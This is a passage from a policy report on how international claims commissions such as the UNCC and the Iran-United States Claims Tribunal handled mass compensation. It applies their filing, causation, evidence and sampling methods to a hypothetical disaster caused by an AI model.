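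Most of the 50,000 firms would have to go without a hearing, because at the Tribunal's pace their claims would take about 900 years. Their average loss of $1.5 million is well above the Tribunal's $250,000 threshold, but prices have more than tripled since 1981, so an equivalent threshold today would be around $900,000. Losses would also vary widely. If the 500 worst-hit firms suffered half of the $75 billion in losses, they would have lost an average of $75 million each, enough to justify a hearing. The other 49,500 would average about $760,000, which is below the updated threshold.

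Hearings for those 500 firms and the 40 governments would cover 540 claims and nearly 70 percent of the money. One tribunal like the one in The Hague would need about ten years to hear them, and three working in parallel would need a little over three years. These estimates are probably optimistic, given how long Iran's claims against the United States have taken.

The right process for death and injury claims is less clear. An average death claim of $500,000 would have exceeded the Tribunal's original threshold, but 10,000 hearings would take about 180 years at the Tribunal's pace. The Tribunal also has little experience with such claims, because it was set up for disputes about contracts and property.

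Some questions would need only one hearing for all claimants. Whether the AI model caused the power failures in a given country matters to every claimant there, from the government to a shopkeeper whose frozen stock spoiled. The full Tribunal's handling of important questions from its chambers is a useful precedent. The developer could argue the question fully once, and a simpler process could then apply the answer to the smaller claims.

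### Why Iran took part, and whether a developer would

Iran had a strong reason to accept the Tribunal because of its assets abroad, and its own claims gave it a reason to stay. Iran was still bringing new cases in 2026, more than thirty years after it stopped replenishing the Security Account.

Forty governments could freeze an AI developer's foreign assets, but they would find it hard to offer the developer the bargain Iran got. The United States had about $10 billion of Iranian assets to transfer and needed only $1 billion of that to open the Security Account. In the example, the reachable money covers only a fifth of the valid losses, so every dollar the governments returned to the developer would leave a dollar less for the victims.

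They could instead offer an end to the lawsuits and continued market access, which a company with large future profits might value highly. A company already ruined by the disaster would gain little from this offer, and its shareholders would not normally have to pay its debts.

The developer would also have few claims of its own. It might allege that a government had seized its property unlawfully, or that customers owed it fees. Governments that owed fees could pay them into a compensation fund, much as the United States wanted to pay its debts to Iran into the Security Account. The Tribunal refused that request, so a new treaty would have to allow such payments expressly.

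The developer's home state might join to stop foreign courts from seizing a major company's assets, or to recover its own citizens' losses. Only the home state could close its courts to claims against the developer, which would give it something valuable to offer. But it wouldn't be under the same pressure as the United States in 1981, when 52 Americans were being held hostage in Iran. If the other governments depended on the developer's AI models for their hospitals and banks, the home state might have the stronger bargaining position.

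In that case the governments could give up some victims' claims to get a deal, as the United States gave up the hostages' right to claim against Iran. The 200,000 injured people would be at particular risk, because their claims are worth a tenth of what the governments want for themselves.

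## Claims filed by governments and claims filed by victims

The United States could bargain away the hostages' claims because international law has traditionally treated an injury to a foreigner as a matter between two governments. Under a rule called diplomatic protection, a state may take up a national's claim against another state. In a 1924 case about a Greek businessman's contracts in Palestine, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state doing this asserts its own right.

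The government therefore decides whether to bring the claim. It can settle for less than the victim lost, or drop the claim in return for something else, and the traditional rule does not oblige it to give the victim the money. A stateless person has no government to bring a claim for them.

Claims commissions have often had governments file the claims because a few dozen governments are easier to deal with than a million people. Under the rules of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries created in 2000 after a border war, each government filed claims for itself and its nationals. The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) also took its claims from governments, but it set rules for what they did with the compensation.

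### Filing through 96 governments

The United Nations Compensation Commission's first decision (1991) let each government file one or more consolidated claims in every category. McGovern notes that governments could submit the departure claims in computerised form. A company filed through the government under whose law it was incorporated, as the Commission's *Decision concerning claims filed by individuals seeking compensation for direct losses* (2001) explains.

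Wooldridge and Elias (2003), in *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission*, count 96 governments that filed claims for their citizens, their companies or themselves. Both authors worked for the UNCC. Seventy-seven governments filed for people who had fled Kuwait or Iraq, and 47 filed for people with serious injuries or a death in the family.

A claimant whose government missed the deadline usually lost the claim. A 1994 notice set the deadline for individual claims at 1 January 1995, although the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the filing of "late" claims of the "bedoun"* (2004) gives 1 January 1996. After the deadline, the Governing Council accepted late claims only if war or civil disorder had caused the delay and someone had already tried to file on time, so claimants whose governments had simply been slow did not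 qualify. It accepted 223 claims from Bosnia and Herzegovina on this basis and rejected several thousand other requests, according to Wooldridge and Elias. It also extended the deadline for people whom Iraq was still detaining and for later landmine injuries.

### Getting the money to the claimants

The UNCC paid the awards to governments, which then had to find the claimants. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Distribution of Payments and Transparency* (1994) required each government to:

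- explain how it would distribute the money, before or immediately after the first payment arrived;
- keep no more than its actual processing costs, up to 1.5 percent of awards in the three categories for smaller individual claims and 3 percent of all others;
- pay claimants within six months;
- report within another three months on whom it had not paid, and why;
- return money meant for people it could not find.

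The largest fee permitted on a $2,500 award was $37.50. If a government's explanations were unsatisfactory, the UNCC's Governing Council could stop sending it money. Later rules required governments to return undistributed money after twelve months, and the UNCC kept it in case the claimant was found. The deadline for locating claimants was 30 September 2006.

According to totals published by the United Nations Compensation Commission, $50.2 million had gone unpaid by that date, mainly because governments could not locate the claimants. This is only 0.1 percent of the $52.3 billion paid, but most of that money went to companies and governments, which are easy to find. Payments on departure claims fell $34.4 million short of awards, which is equivalent to roughly 9,300 claims at the average award of about $3,700, or 1 percent of the successful departure claims.

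These are good results if the governments' reports were accurate. However, the UNCC began requiring audit certificates only in September 2003, according to its *Distribution of Compensation Awards by Submitting Entities*, and it had finished paying nearly all the small claims three years earlier. Outsiders could not easily check the payments either, because the UNCC's *Decision Concerning Part One of the First Instalment of Individual Claims* (1998) kept the list of individual awards confidential and gave each government only its own part.

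### People without a willing government

Hundreds of thousands of Palestinians lived in Kuwait before the invasion, and many had no state to file for them. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Guidelines relating to paragraph 19 of the Criteria for Expedited Processing* (1991) let the Governing Council ask another "person, authority or body" to file on their behalf. Thirteen offices of the UN Development Programme, the UN refugee agency and UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, did so. These offices had to follow the same rules as governments when they distributed the money.

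In December 2001 the Governing Council of the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) agreed to accept late claims from Palestinians who might not have had a proper chance to file. The UNCC decided these claims between 2003 and 2005, more than twelve years after the Gulf War. They included 404 claims for larger losses, which the Palestinian Authority filed.

The bedoun, a largely stateless Arab minority in Kuwait, could not file claims on their own, so their compensation depended on Kuwait choosing to file for them. They did not receive citizenship around the time of Kuwait's independence in 1961, and Kuwait classes them as "illegal residents", according to the UK Home Office. UNCC rules had always allowed governments to file for residents who were not their nationals, but did not require them to. Kuwait asked to file for the bedoun in March 2003, long after the deadline, and the Governing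 Council agreed the next year to pay $2,500 to each person who met its criteria. It eventually approved 31,715 of Kuwait's 31,868 claims, for a total of $79.3 million, according to a closing statement published by the United Nations Compensation Commission (2023).

### One claim for hundreds of thousands of Egyptian workers

Before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Egyptians working in Iraq sent their wages home through two Iraqi banks. A worker deposited dinars and received a yellow slip, the bank sent a payment order to a bank in Egypt, and the dollars arrived about a month later. The transfers stopped after the invasion.

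In December 1993 Egypt's central bank filed a single claim for all of these workers, covering about 1.24 million transfers worth $491 million. The United Nations Compensation Commission's table of totals lists 915,527 workers, but its *Category C* gives the number only as over 800,000.

A panel of three commissioners first considered an issue common to every transfer, which was whether the invasion had prevented the deposit from reaching Egypt. It excluded deposits made before 2 July 1990, which made up most of the claim, because they should normally have arrived before the invasion began on 2 August.

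Egypt then had to produce the payment orders for the remaining deposits and a list of the workers. The names arrived in June 1996 on 42 computer diskettes, two and a half years after Egypt filed the claim. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Final Report and Recommendations of the Panel of Commissioners* (1997) records that Egypt had payment orders for 224,602 transfers, worth $84.8 million. Iraq compared them with its own bank records and raised no objection to $70.9 million, which the panel accepted without further checks. Most of the rest depended on legal points that the panel could also answer once, rather than for each transfer.

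UNCC staff had to look up only about 1,260 individual claims. Iraq said 905 people had no payment order, and the staff found orders for 120 of them. They also found that 142 amounts on Egypt's list were too high, and that none of 181 supposed duplicates was a duplicate. The panel awarded $84.4 million for 223,817 transfers, an average of $377 each. Iraq had wanted every worker to file a separate form, which would have been far too expensive for claims this small.

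But the method worked only for workers whose payment orders had reached Egypt. Iraq had earlier told the panel that its banks issued $118.1 million in payment orders after 2 August 1990. Egypt argued that some orders were lost because the war disrupted the post, and the panel admitted that the true total "may well exceed" the amount Egypt could document. Still, the panel would not award money to people it could not name. It also noted that Egypt had submitted no sample yellow slips or sworn statements from depositors.

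A worker might well have kept his yellow slip at home, but he had no individual claim to submit it with. If the two governments' figures covered the same deposits, the gap was about $33 million, or about 88,000 average-sized transfers.

Two decades later, in 2012, Iraq was repaying around 620,000 Egyptian workers under a deal between the two governments, according to Ahram Online's *Egyptians receive a third of deferred Iraqi transfers* (2012). Amwal Al Ghad's *AAIB Disburses 12,000 Yellow Remittances* puts the debt at $408 million, close to the $407 million that the UNCC had turned down, so it was probably mostly the same money. Claimants could collect it by showing the original slip or a passport.

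### Direct filing in Ukraine

Ukrainians file their own claims with the Register of Damage through Diia, the Ukrainian government's app and website for public services. They log in with an electronic identity, fill in a form and attach their evidence. This avoids the Egyptian workers' problem, because each person can submit whatever documents they have.

According to Just Security, the Register had received almost 150,000 claims and recorded more than 45,000 of them by 30 April 2026, two years after it opened. The recorded claims concern dead or missing close relatives and damaged or destroyed buildings. Individuals file claims in the A categories. On 29 April 2026 the Register opened B categories for the Ukrainian state, including local authorities, and C categories for companies and other organisations.

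Victims file for themselves but still depend on the state's digital records. A foreign student injured in Kharkiv may have no Ukrainian electronic identity. An elderly widow may have no smartphone, and someone in occupied territory may be afraid to use a Ukrainian government app. A homeowner whose title exists only in a paper archive may first have to get it added to the electronic property register. Relatives or local officials can help some of these people.

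The Register has received about 6,000 claims a month. At that rate, the five million small claims in the hypothetical disaster would take nearly 70 years to file. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Register opened its categories gradually and Ukrainians have little reason to hurry while there is no fund to pay them. But nobody has used a system like this to collect millions of compensation claims.

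### Difficult cases in the invented disaster

Suppose a market trader lost $2,000 of fish when the electricity failed. Her government could list her with thousands of other traders if it had good tax records, but if its records were weak, she might not appear on any list. Rich countries' records could have gaps too, because the AI model disrupted payment systems and some transactions from those nine days may never have been recorded. The commission should therefore accept paper claims that town halls, traders' associations or UN agencies gather. It should also ask for claimants' own receipts and photographs at the start, which Egypt did not do with the yellow slips.

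If a government diverted its citizens' money, the UNCC's remedy would be to stop further payments to that government. This mostly hurts the claimants who are still waiting, and it does nothing once the last payment has gone out. In the example, the average government's own claims are worth ten times as much as its citizens' small claims, so the commission could deduct any missing money from the government's own award and pay the victims directly. It could also pay everyone through a bank or mobile-money account from the outset, which would have been much harder in the 1990s. Governments, which would write the treaty, might resist this.

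A country might also refuse to join the treaty, perhaps under pressure from the developer's home state. Its citizens would then have no government to file for them, even though they did nothing wrong. The commission could let them file directly or through a UN agency. Their government would then get the benefits of the treaty without paying for the commission, but if the commission accepted governments' own claims only from members, the average government would still have a $2.5 billion incentive to join.

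A Filipino nurse might be injured while working in a hospital in Milan. Under the usual UNCC arrangement, the Philippines would file for her, but her medical records would be in Italy. Under the Ukraine Convention, eligibility depends on where the damage happened. The simplest solution is to let her file through either country and give her one claim number so that she cannot collect twice. A migrant without legal papers might not dare to approach either government and would need to file directly.

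### Letting individuals file when governments do not

A mixed system could handle most of these cases. Governments would have a year, for example, to file for everyone they could identify, and would send each person a notice with the claim number and amount. Anyone who was left out or thought the details were wrong would have another six months to file directly with the commission. Refugees could ask from the start that their government not act for them. Independent groups could help people file, following the example of Germany's forced-labour programme, which used partner organisations rather than relying only on governments.

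Direct filing would add a lot of work for the commission. If even 5 percent of the small claimants filed directly, it would receive 250,000 claims from them, far more than Ukraine's Register had received in just over two years. Some governments might leave difficult claimants to the commission to save money. The treaty could discourage this by charging those governments for the extra work.

Duplicate claims would be another problem. A list of decisions by the United Nations Compensation Commission includes four special reports from 2002 to 2005 on overlapping claims by Kuwaiti companies, plus a separate ruling on rival claims to own the same business. A shopkeeper's $2,000 loss should be simpler to handle, provided the government and the shopkeeper use the same identity number.

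The 50,000 firms could reasonably file for themselves, as Americans with large claims did at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. The injured and the families of the dead should also have that choice from the beginning, because their claims number only 210,000 and are worth much more than the small ones. Even with direct filing, a government could trade those claims away in a settlement with the developer unless the treaty provided that each claim belongs to the victim and that no government can waive it without the victim's consent.

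## Proving cause and loss when evidence is thin

Someone has to connect the loss to the disaster, no matter who files the claim. Security Council Resolution 687 made Iraq liable for "direct" loss but did not define the word, so the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) had to work out what it covered.

### What counted as a direct loss

The Governing Council began with a list. Under the UN Compensation Commission's *Criteria for Expedited Processing of Urgent Claims* (1991), a loss was direct if it resulted from any of these events:

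- military operations, or the threat of military action, by either side between 2 August 1990 and 2 March 1991;
- leaving Iraq or Kuwait in that period, being unable to leave, or deciding not to return;
- actions by Iraqi officials, or by bodies that Iraq controlled, in connection with the invasion or occupation;
- the breakdown of civil order in Kuwait or Iraq;
- hostage-taking or other illegal detention.

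The list covered both sides' military operations, so Iraq also had to pay for damage from coalition bombs. A family whose house had burned down did not need to find out whose weapon had hit it.

The UN Compensation Commission's *Criteria for additional Categories of Claims* (1992) used the same five events for companies, governments and large individual claims. Claimants could rely on something outside the list, but then they had to prove that the loss was direct.

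Panels of commissioners decided how close the connection between the invasion and a loss had to be, which depended heavily on where the loss occurred. The UN Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners Concerning the First* (1998) covers four companies, including the Korean builder Hyundai, which had 21 projects in Kuwait, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. In Kuwait, a company had to show only that its business was running on the day of the invasion and that it had suffered a loss. In Iraq, it was enough that the workforce had left and the equipment had stood unguarded. Because Iraq never occupied Saudi Arabia, Hyundai had to link each loss there to a particular military event or to a credible and serious threat.

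The same panel rejected a claim by an Indian builder that had missed the chance to bid for a project in Sri Lanka. The company said its losses in Iraq had left it unable to obtain the financial guarantees it needed for the bid. If that was true, it would have bid but for the invasion, and the claim would have passed the usual English test of causation. The panel still refused to pay, because the loss came from the invasion's economic effects on the company and not from the invasion itself. The requirement that a loss be "direct" was therefore stricter than the "but for" test. The UN Compensation Commission's *Propositions and Conclusions on Compensation for Business Losses* (1992) also excluded sales that a company expected only because a customer had bought from it before.

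A treaty on the hypothetical AI disaster could use a similar list, covering the failure of a hospital, payment system or electricity supply during the nine days. It could also copy the distinction between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. A bakery inside a blackout area would have to show that it had been open and had lost stock, while an exporter elsewhere would have to identify the order it lost and explain why.

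### Losses from the trade embargo

Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council banned almost all trade with both countries. The UN Compensation Commission's *Compensation for Business Losses Resulting from Iraq's Unlawful Invasion and Occupation* (1993) excluded losses caused solely by this embargo, on the ground that their link to the invasion was "not sufficiently direct". It also excluded the embargo's wider effects, such as an exporter's cost of finding new customers.

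Many losses had two causes, the invasion and the embargo. Suppose a ship carrying machine parts to Kuwait turned back on 10 August. The port was unsafe because of the invasion, and unloading there would have broken the embargo. Under a strict "but for" test, Iraq would not be liable, because the ship would have turned back because of the embargo even if the port had been safe. The Governing Council called these "parallel causes" and in principle allowed full compensation. But claimants could not recover any part of a loss that the embargo alone had caused.

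The official reason for excluding embargo losses is not very convincing, since an embargo was a fairly predictable response to the invasion of a neighbour. The exclusion makes more sense as a way to limit total compensation, because the embargo was still in force when the Governing Council made its decision, and companies all over the world had lost Iraqi customers.

Governments would have to make a similar distinction after an AI disaster, because many would order hospitals and banks to disconnect the AI model. The 1998 panel allowed companies to recover the reasonable cost of protecting their property, such as the cost of tarpaulins and coatings that a Russian contractor put on equipment it was leaving behind. An emergency disconnection during the nine days serves the same purpose, and the treaty should cover the resulting losses. If a government then banned the model for another six months,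 a clinic's lost income would be more like an embargo loss.

### How much proof was enough

The UNCC asked for more evidence as the amount of money rose:

| Claim | What the claimant had to provide |
|---|---|
| Fixed payment for leaving Iraq or Kuwait | Simple documents showing the departure and its date |
| Fixed payment for serious injury | Simple documents showing the injury and its date |
| Fixed payment for a death | Simple documents showing the death and the family relationship |
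| Individual losses up to $100,000 | The "reasonable minimum" of evidence, with less expected below about $20,000 |
| Larger losses, and all claims by companies and governments | Documents and other evidence sufficient to show what happened and the amount lost |

The UN Compensation Commission's *Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners Concerning Individual Claims* (1994) explains why so little evidence was accepted for the smaller claims. It covers the first 1,119 claims for death and serious injury. Mohamed Bennouna, who had questioned the Security Council's power to decide a state's responsibility, chaired the panel.

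Most claimants had very few documents. Thousands of people had fled, gone into hiding or spent the occupation in detention, and many could not go back to look for their papers. Many doctors and hospital clerks had also left Kuwait, so those who remained could prepare far fewer medical reports and death certificates than usual. The panel therefore accepted death certificates issued months after the death. For injuries, it sometimes accepted witness statements or the claimant's own account.

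But the panel required some evidence in every case. Many Arabic names include the father's name, and some claimants offered nothing else to show that they were related to the deceased. The panel asked these claimants' governments for more information before it would recommend payment.

The panel also noticed that the quality of the evidence depended on the claimant's government. Some had officials help people complete the forms and check their documents, while others did much less. A claim could therefore be poorly documented because the claimant had received no help.

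The panel recommended payment for 670 claims and rejected 307. It transferred most of the others to another panel or asked for more information.

### How presumptions work

Claimants for death and injury also had to connect the harm to the invasion, and the panel used presumptions to make this easier.

If someone died in a car crash in Kuwait on 3 August 1990, the day after the invasion, the family had to prove the crash, its date and its place. The panel then presumed that the crash resulted from the breakdown of civil order, which the family could hardly have proved. The panel applied the same presumption to crashes just before 2 March 1991. For a crash in November 1990, the family needed clear evidence of a link, unless an Iraqi military vehicle was involved.

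This rule leads to mistakes in both directions. If the driver on 3 August was drunk, Iraq pays for an ordinary accident. If a driver died in November because there were no police to control a junction, the family may receive nothing.

The other side can normally rebut a presumption by producing evidence against it. Iraq had thirty days to comment on reports that described the issues in the urgent claims, such as whether road accidents were too remote from the invasion. It had little chance to dispute the facts of individual claims, for example by showing that a particular driver had been drunk. Iraq had nothing to rebut in departure claims because the reason for leaving did not matter, so a worker with a ticket home for 5 August qualified in the same way as one who fled from gunfire.

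A presumption is easier to defend when there is evidence that the proven fact and the presumed fact usually occur together. Many Kuwaitis said that Iraqi forces had tortured them in detention, but most had no medical records. The panel's medical expert explained that victims often avoid doctors and that some forms of torture leave no scars. The panel agreed to accept their accounts if the Red Cross or another official body confirmed that they had been detained. It relied partly on two studies in which 337 of 430 former detainees, or 78 percent, reported torture or similar abuse. The studies also used detainees' own accounts, but they suggest that most of the resulting awards were correct.

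The panel was more cautious about deaths from poor medical care. By the end of the occupation, Kuwait had only about a fifth of its former health workers, and the hospitals still open were running at 10 to 20 percent of capacity. Even so, the panel did not presume that these conditions had caused every hospital death. The patient had to have lacked normally indispensable treatment and to have deteriorated acutely, rather than through the usual course of an existing illness. Diabetics who died because they could not get their drugs met this test.

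Strong evidence did not help if the harm came from someone other than Iraq. Some Jordanians who had lived in Kuwait said that Kuwaitis had mistreated them around the time of the liberation. The panel found their claims "well-substantiated" but could not recommend payment, because Iraq had no control over the people responsible.

### Fifty thousand hospital deaths

Suppose all 10,000 people killed in the invented disaster were hospital patients. The affected hospitals would normally record 40,000 deaths in a nine-day period, but this time they recorded 50,000.

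The difference is strong evidence that the failure killed about 10,000 people, but it does not show which people. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, there is a 20 percent chance that the failure caused any one of the 50,000 deaths. English and American courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. A 20 percent chance does not meet that test, so every family loses and the developer pays nothing.

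English courts have applied this rule strictly. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1987, a hospital had failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury for several days. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25 percent chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of his damages for losing that chance, but the House of Lords overturned the award.

A commission could do what the trial judge did and pay all 50,000 families 20 percent of $500,000, or $100,000 each. The developer would then pay $5 billion, which is the correct total. But $4 billion of it would go to the 40,000 families whose relatives would have died anyway, and the other 10,000 families would receive a fifth of what they are owed.

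With individual proof, doctors would review each patient's records, and the commission would pay $500,000 for each death they attributed to the failure. The cost is manageable, since ten hours per file at $200 an hour comes to $100 million, or 2 percent of the money at stake. But many files would not show whether the failure caused the death, especially if the hospital's computers were down. Suppose the doctors correctly identified half of the 10,000 deaths the failure caused and wrongly attributed 5 percent of the other 40,000 to it. They would approve 5,000 valid claims and 2,000 invalid ones, and 5,000 families with valid claims would get nothing.

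The commission could also look for groups of deaths that the failure probably caused. Suppose 8,000 patients died in wards where ventilators stopped, and hospitals would normally have expected 2,000 deaths there. Each of those deaths has a 75 percent chance of being an extra one, so the commission could presume that the failure caused it. Among the other 42,000 patients who died, 4,000 deaths were extra, so the chance for each is less than 10 percent.

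| Rule | Families paid | Payment each | Total paid | Amount reaching the right families |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "More likely than not", using the overall figures | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 percent for everyone | 50,000 | $100,000 | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Individual proof, with the errors above | 7,000 | $500,000 | $3.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Presumption for ventilator wards | 8,000 | $500,000 | $4 billion | $3 billion |
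| Separate percentages for each group | 50,000 | $375,000 or about $47,600 | $5 billion | $2.4 billion |

The presumption gets the most money to the right families, but it leaves 4,000 of them out. The commission could reduce that number by letting everyone outside the ventilator wards submit medical records, much as the UNCC panel let families prove a link for car crashes its presumption didn't cover. Paying everyone the same percentage is the better choice only if the commission can't find useful groups and the records are very poor.

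The developer would probably dispute the estimate of 40,000 expected deaths. If the true figure was 42,000, perhaps because of a flu outbreak, the failure caused 8,000 deaths and the total falls by $1 billion. The count can also miss people, because a patient who died on the second day because of the failure might otherwise have died on the eighth. One hearing for all the families could settle the estimate.

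For simplicity, the example assumes from here on that the commission has identified the 10,000 people whom the failure killed.

### Who holds the evidence about an AI system

To decide which wards belong in the ventilator group, the commission would need to know when each ward lost power and whether the AI model was responsible. The families would not have this information. The developer might have logs of the instructions the model received and the actions it took, and records of which version ran where. The hospital would have equipment alarm logs and patient charts, and the electricity company would have control room records.

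The UNCC faced a different problem, because people who fled Kuwait had often lost their documents, whereas a patient's family never had the model's logs. Asking the family for less evidence would help, but the commission still would not know what the model did.

The treaty should therefore require the developer and its customers to start preserving these records as soon as a disaster begins, and to disclose them to the commission. Ordinary retention periods may be too short. The EU's AI Act sets a general minimum of six months for logs from high-risk AI systems, but the UNCC sent its claim forms only sixteen months after the invasion of Kuwait.

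If claimants showed that a hospital had been using the model, and the developer could not produce logs that it had a duty to keep, the commission could presume that the model caused the hospital's failure. The developer could rebut this presumption, perhaps with the electricity company's records showing that a storm had brought down the local power line.

Some of these presumptions would be wrong, because the disaster itself might have destroyed the logs. They would also establish only why the hospital failed. A commission would need medical evidence, not the model's logs, to decide whether a particular patient would have survived.

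The presumption would also be a weak deterrent for a developer that was already insolvent. A company with $40 billion in collectable assets and $200 billion in liabilities loses nothing if the commission adds another $5 billion. Its managers might still want to hide embarrassing records. Personal penalties for destroying logs would give them a reason not to, and if an independent body held a copy, destroying the company's logs would no longer hide what they contained.

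The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, takes a similar approach. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, but not that the defect caused the harm. The defendant has to disclose only evidence "at its disposal", so the duty may not help much if the developer has already deleted the logs.

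Article 10 separately requires a court to presume a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect. The court must also presume a link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a link is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

These rules could produce erratic results for the 50,000 hospital deaths. A court might decide that death is a typical result of a hospital power failure and presume causation in every case, which would cost the developer $25 billion. The developer would reply that 80 percent of the patients would have died anyway. If the court accepted that rebuttal in every case, every family would lose again.

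The directive also leaves out most of the losses in the example. It compensates only individuals, which excludes the $175 billion claimed by firms and governments. It does not cover property used only for work either, so the market trader who lost $2,000 of fish could not claim under it.

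## Deciding millions of claims by data matching and sampling

Suppose that 6.25 million people, including the market trader who lost $2,000 of fish, file small claims after the hypothetical disaster, and that 5 million of the claims are valid. If 1,000 examiners each decided 1,000 claims a year, they would need 6.25 years to decide them all. The UNCC had fewer claims but a staff of only about 300, according to McGovern, so it relied heavily on computers and statistics.

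A panel of commissioners described these methods in its March 1996 report on 62,337 individual claims of up to $100,000 each. The report is an annex to the UN Compensation Commission's *Letter Dated 6 June 1996 from the President of the Governing Council* (1996).

### Registration and duplicate checks

The UNCC had about 430,000 claims of this type. The form covered more than 20 kinds of loss, and the average claimant reported about three, so the panel had to make up to 1.3 million separate decisions.

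Kuwait and Egypt filed about 258,000 of the claims electronically, using software that the UNCC gave them. Other governments sent about 165,000 claims on paper, with 7 million pages of forms and attachments. UNCC staff registered each claim and sent a copy to a data-entry firm, which typed everything in twice and compared the two versions.

Many of the forms contained errors. Claimants had used the wrong pages, left out the currency, added up their losses incorrectly or claimed the same loss twice. Some evidence was attached to somebody else's claim. The staff wrote rules for handling the common errors and set aside the claims that the rules could not fix.

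A computer program then compared names and other identifying details to find people who had filed twice, in the same category or in two different ones. The panel admitted that the staff would struggle to find every duplicate and asked governments to run their own checks before paying anyone.

### Matching departure claims with travel records

The UNCC checked that claimants had left Iraq or Kuwait by comparing their claims with arrival and departure records from independent sources, as McGovern explains. The first group, approved in October 1994, contained 53,845 claims, according to the UNCC's *Decision Concerning the First Instalment of Claims* (1994). The last regular group followed only two years later.

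A match is good evidence that someone left, but a missing record proves little, because border officials could not record everyone in a mass flight. The UNCC therefore also used sampling to decide more than 500,000 of the departure claims.

A commission for the AI disaster could match claimants' addresses with the electricity companies' records of which streets lost power. This would show that the market trader's freezer had probably stopped working, but not whether it held any fish.

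### Grouping and sampling

Sampling works best when the claims in a group resemble each other. For departure claims, statisticians drew a separate random sample for each country with more than 100 claims, and staff read every claim from the other countries. Notes to the departure panel's fourth report, reprinted in the UN Compensation Commission's *United Nations Compensation Commission* (1996), explain how the panel extended the sample results to unread claims.

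Claimants had ticked boxes on the form to show what evidence they were attaching, such as a boarding pass or a passport stamp. For each type of evidence, staff worked out how often it proved that the person had left. In a made-up example in the notes, 97 percent of the passport stamps in a sample are conclusive, but only 88 percent of the identity cards are. The panel would pay everyone in that country who had ticked the box for a passport stamp, and would ask the government for the paper files of people who had only an identity card.

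The panel on claims up to $100,000 used sampling for people who had hidden from Iraqi forces or been held hostage. It treated Kuwaitis separately from citizens of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because Iraq had deliberately taken many OECD citizens hostage. The panel's criteria were met by:

- 99.5 percent of sampled Kuwaiti claims for forced hiding;
- every sampled OECD claim for forced hiding;
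- about 94 percent of sampled OECD claims for more than three days' detention.

The panel decided to pay all three groups for the number of days each person had stated on the form. It did not reduce the payments for the 6 percent of detention claims that had failed, so it probably paid some people who did not qualify. Its report omits the sample sizes, so readers cannot calculate from it how reliable these percentages are.

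### How large a sample has to be

For a fairly large random sample, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of sampled claims that are valid and n is the number of claims sampled. In about 95 percent of samples, the true share would fall within this margin of the sample's share.

Suppose examiners check 1,000 randomly chosen small claims and find 800 valid. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.5 percentage points. Across 6.25 million claims, that is about 155,000 claims, or $310 million at $2,000 each. This is about 3 percent of the $10 billion at stake, and the examiners have read fewer than one claim in 6,000. A sample of 4,000 would halve the margin.

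Once a group of claims is large, its size hardly affects how many claims must be sampled. For the same margin of error, a country with 10,000 claims needs a sample of about 900, and a country with a million needs about 980. Separate samples for all 40 countries would require up to 39,000 files, which 1,000 examiners could review in two weeks.

The formula accounts only for random error from sampling. If the examiners mistakenly accept a tenth of the invalid claims they see, they will report that about 82 percent are valid, and a larger sample will not correct that mistake.

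### Accurate totals and wrong individual decisions

As with the hospital deaths, even a perfect estimate of the total does not show which claims are valid. If the commission paid every claimant 80 percent of $2,000, 5 million people with valid claims would each lose $400, and 1.25 million people with invalid claims would each receive $1,600.

Stratifying, which means sampling separately within groups, reduces this problem if the groups differ enough. Suppose the electricity records show that 5 million claims come from places with a confirmed power cut, and examiners find that 92 percent of these are valid. Of the other 1.25 million, only 32 percent are valid. Sampling 800 claims from the first group and 200 from the second would cut the margin of error for the total from 2.5 percentage points to 2. More importantly, the commission could treat the two groups differently:

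| Rule | Total paid | Paid on invalid claims | Shortfall on valid claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay every claim in full | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0 |
| Pay everyone 80 percent | $10 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Pay 92 percent in power-cut areas and 32 percent elsewhere | $10 billion | $1.28 billion | $1.28 billion |
| Pay in full in power-cut areas and examine the rest | $10.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $0 |

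The last rule is closest to what the UNCC did and looks like the best choice here. The 1,000 examiners could finish the 1.25 million remaining claims in 15 months, assuming they made no mistakes. However, the rule would overpay by $800 million, and because money is already short, other victims would receive less.

### Using formulas and regression to set amounts

The panel also had to decide how much each person had lost. For cars, it paid the lowest of the amount claimed, the original cost and the value in a table of market prices for that make, model and year.

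For lost wages, the panel started with seven months' income. It tested this rule on 60,374 claims, about 60 percent of them from people earning less than $750 a month. The formula reduced the total claimed by about 47 percent. People who earned more than $750 received the formula amount or their claimed amount, whichever was lower. Those who earned less received the full formula amount, because many had struggled to describe their losses on the form. For example, a cleaner earning $300 a month would have received $2,100 even if she had claimed only $1,500.

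For household goods and departure costs, the panel used regression, a statistical method that predicts one quantity from several others. It compared each claim with those of similar people, taking account of factors such as income, age, marital status, gender and the government that had filed the claim. Two professors at the University of Geneva, Yves Balasko and Gilbert Ritschard, helped build the models from 56,092 property claims and 7,343 claims for departure costs. They first removed unusually large or small amounts and converted the rest to logarithms, because most claims were small and a few were very large.

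The property models worked fairly well, explaining 78 percent of the variation in claims for furniture and personal effects and 69 percent for clothing. The models for departure costs explained only 37 to 48 percent. Each claimant received the predicted amount or the amount claimed, whichever was lower.

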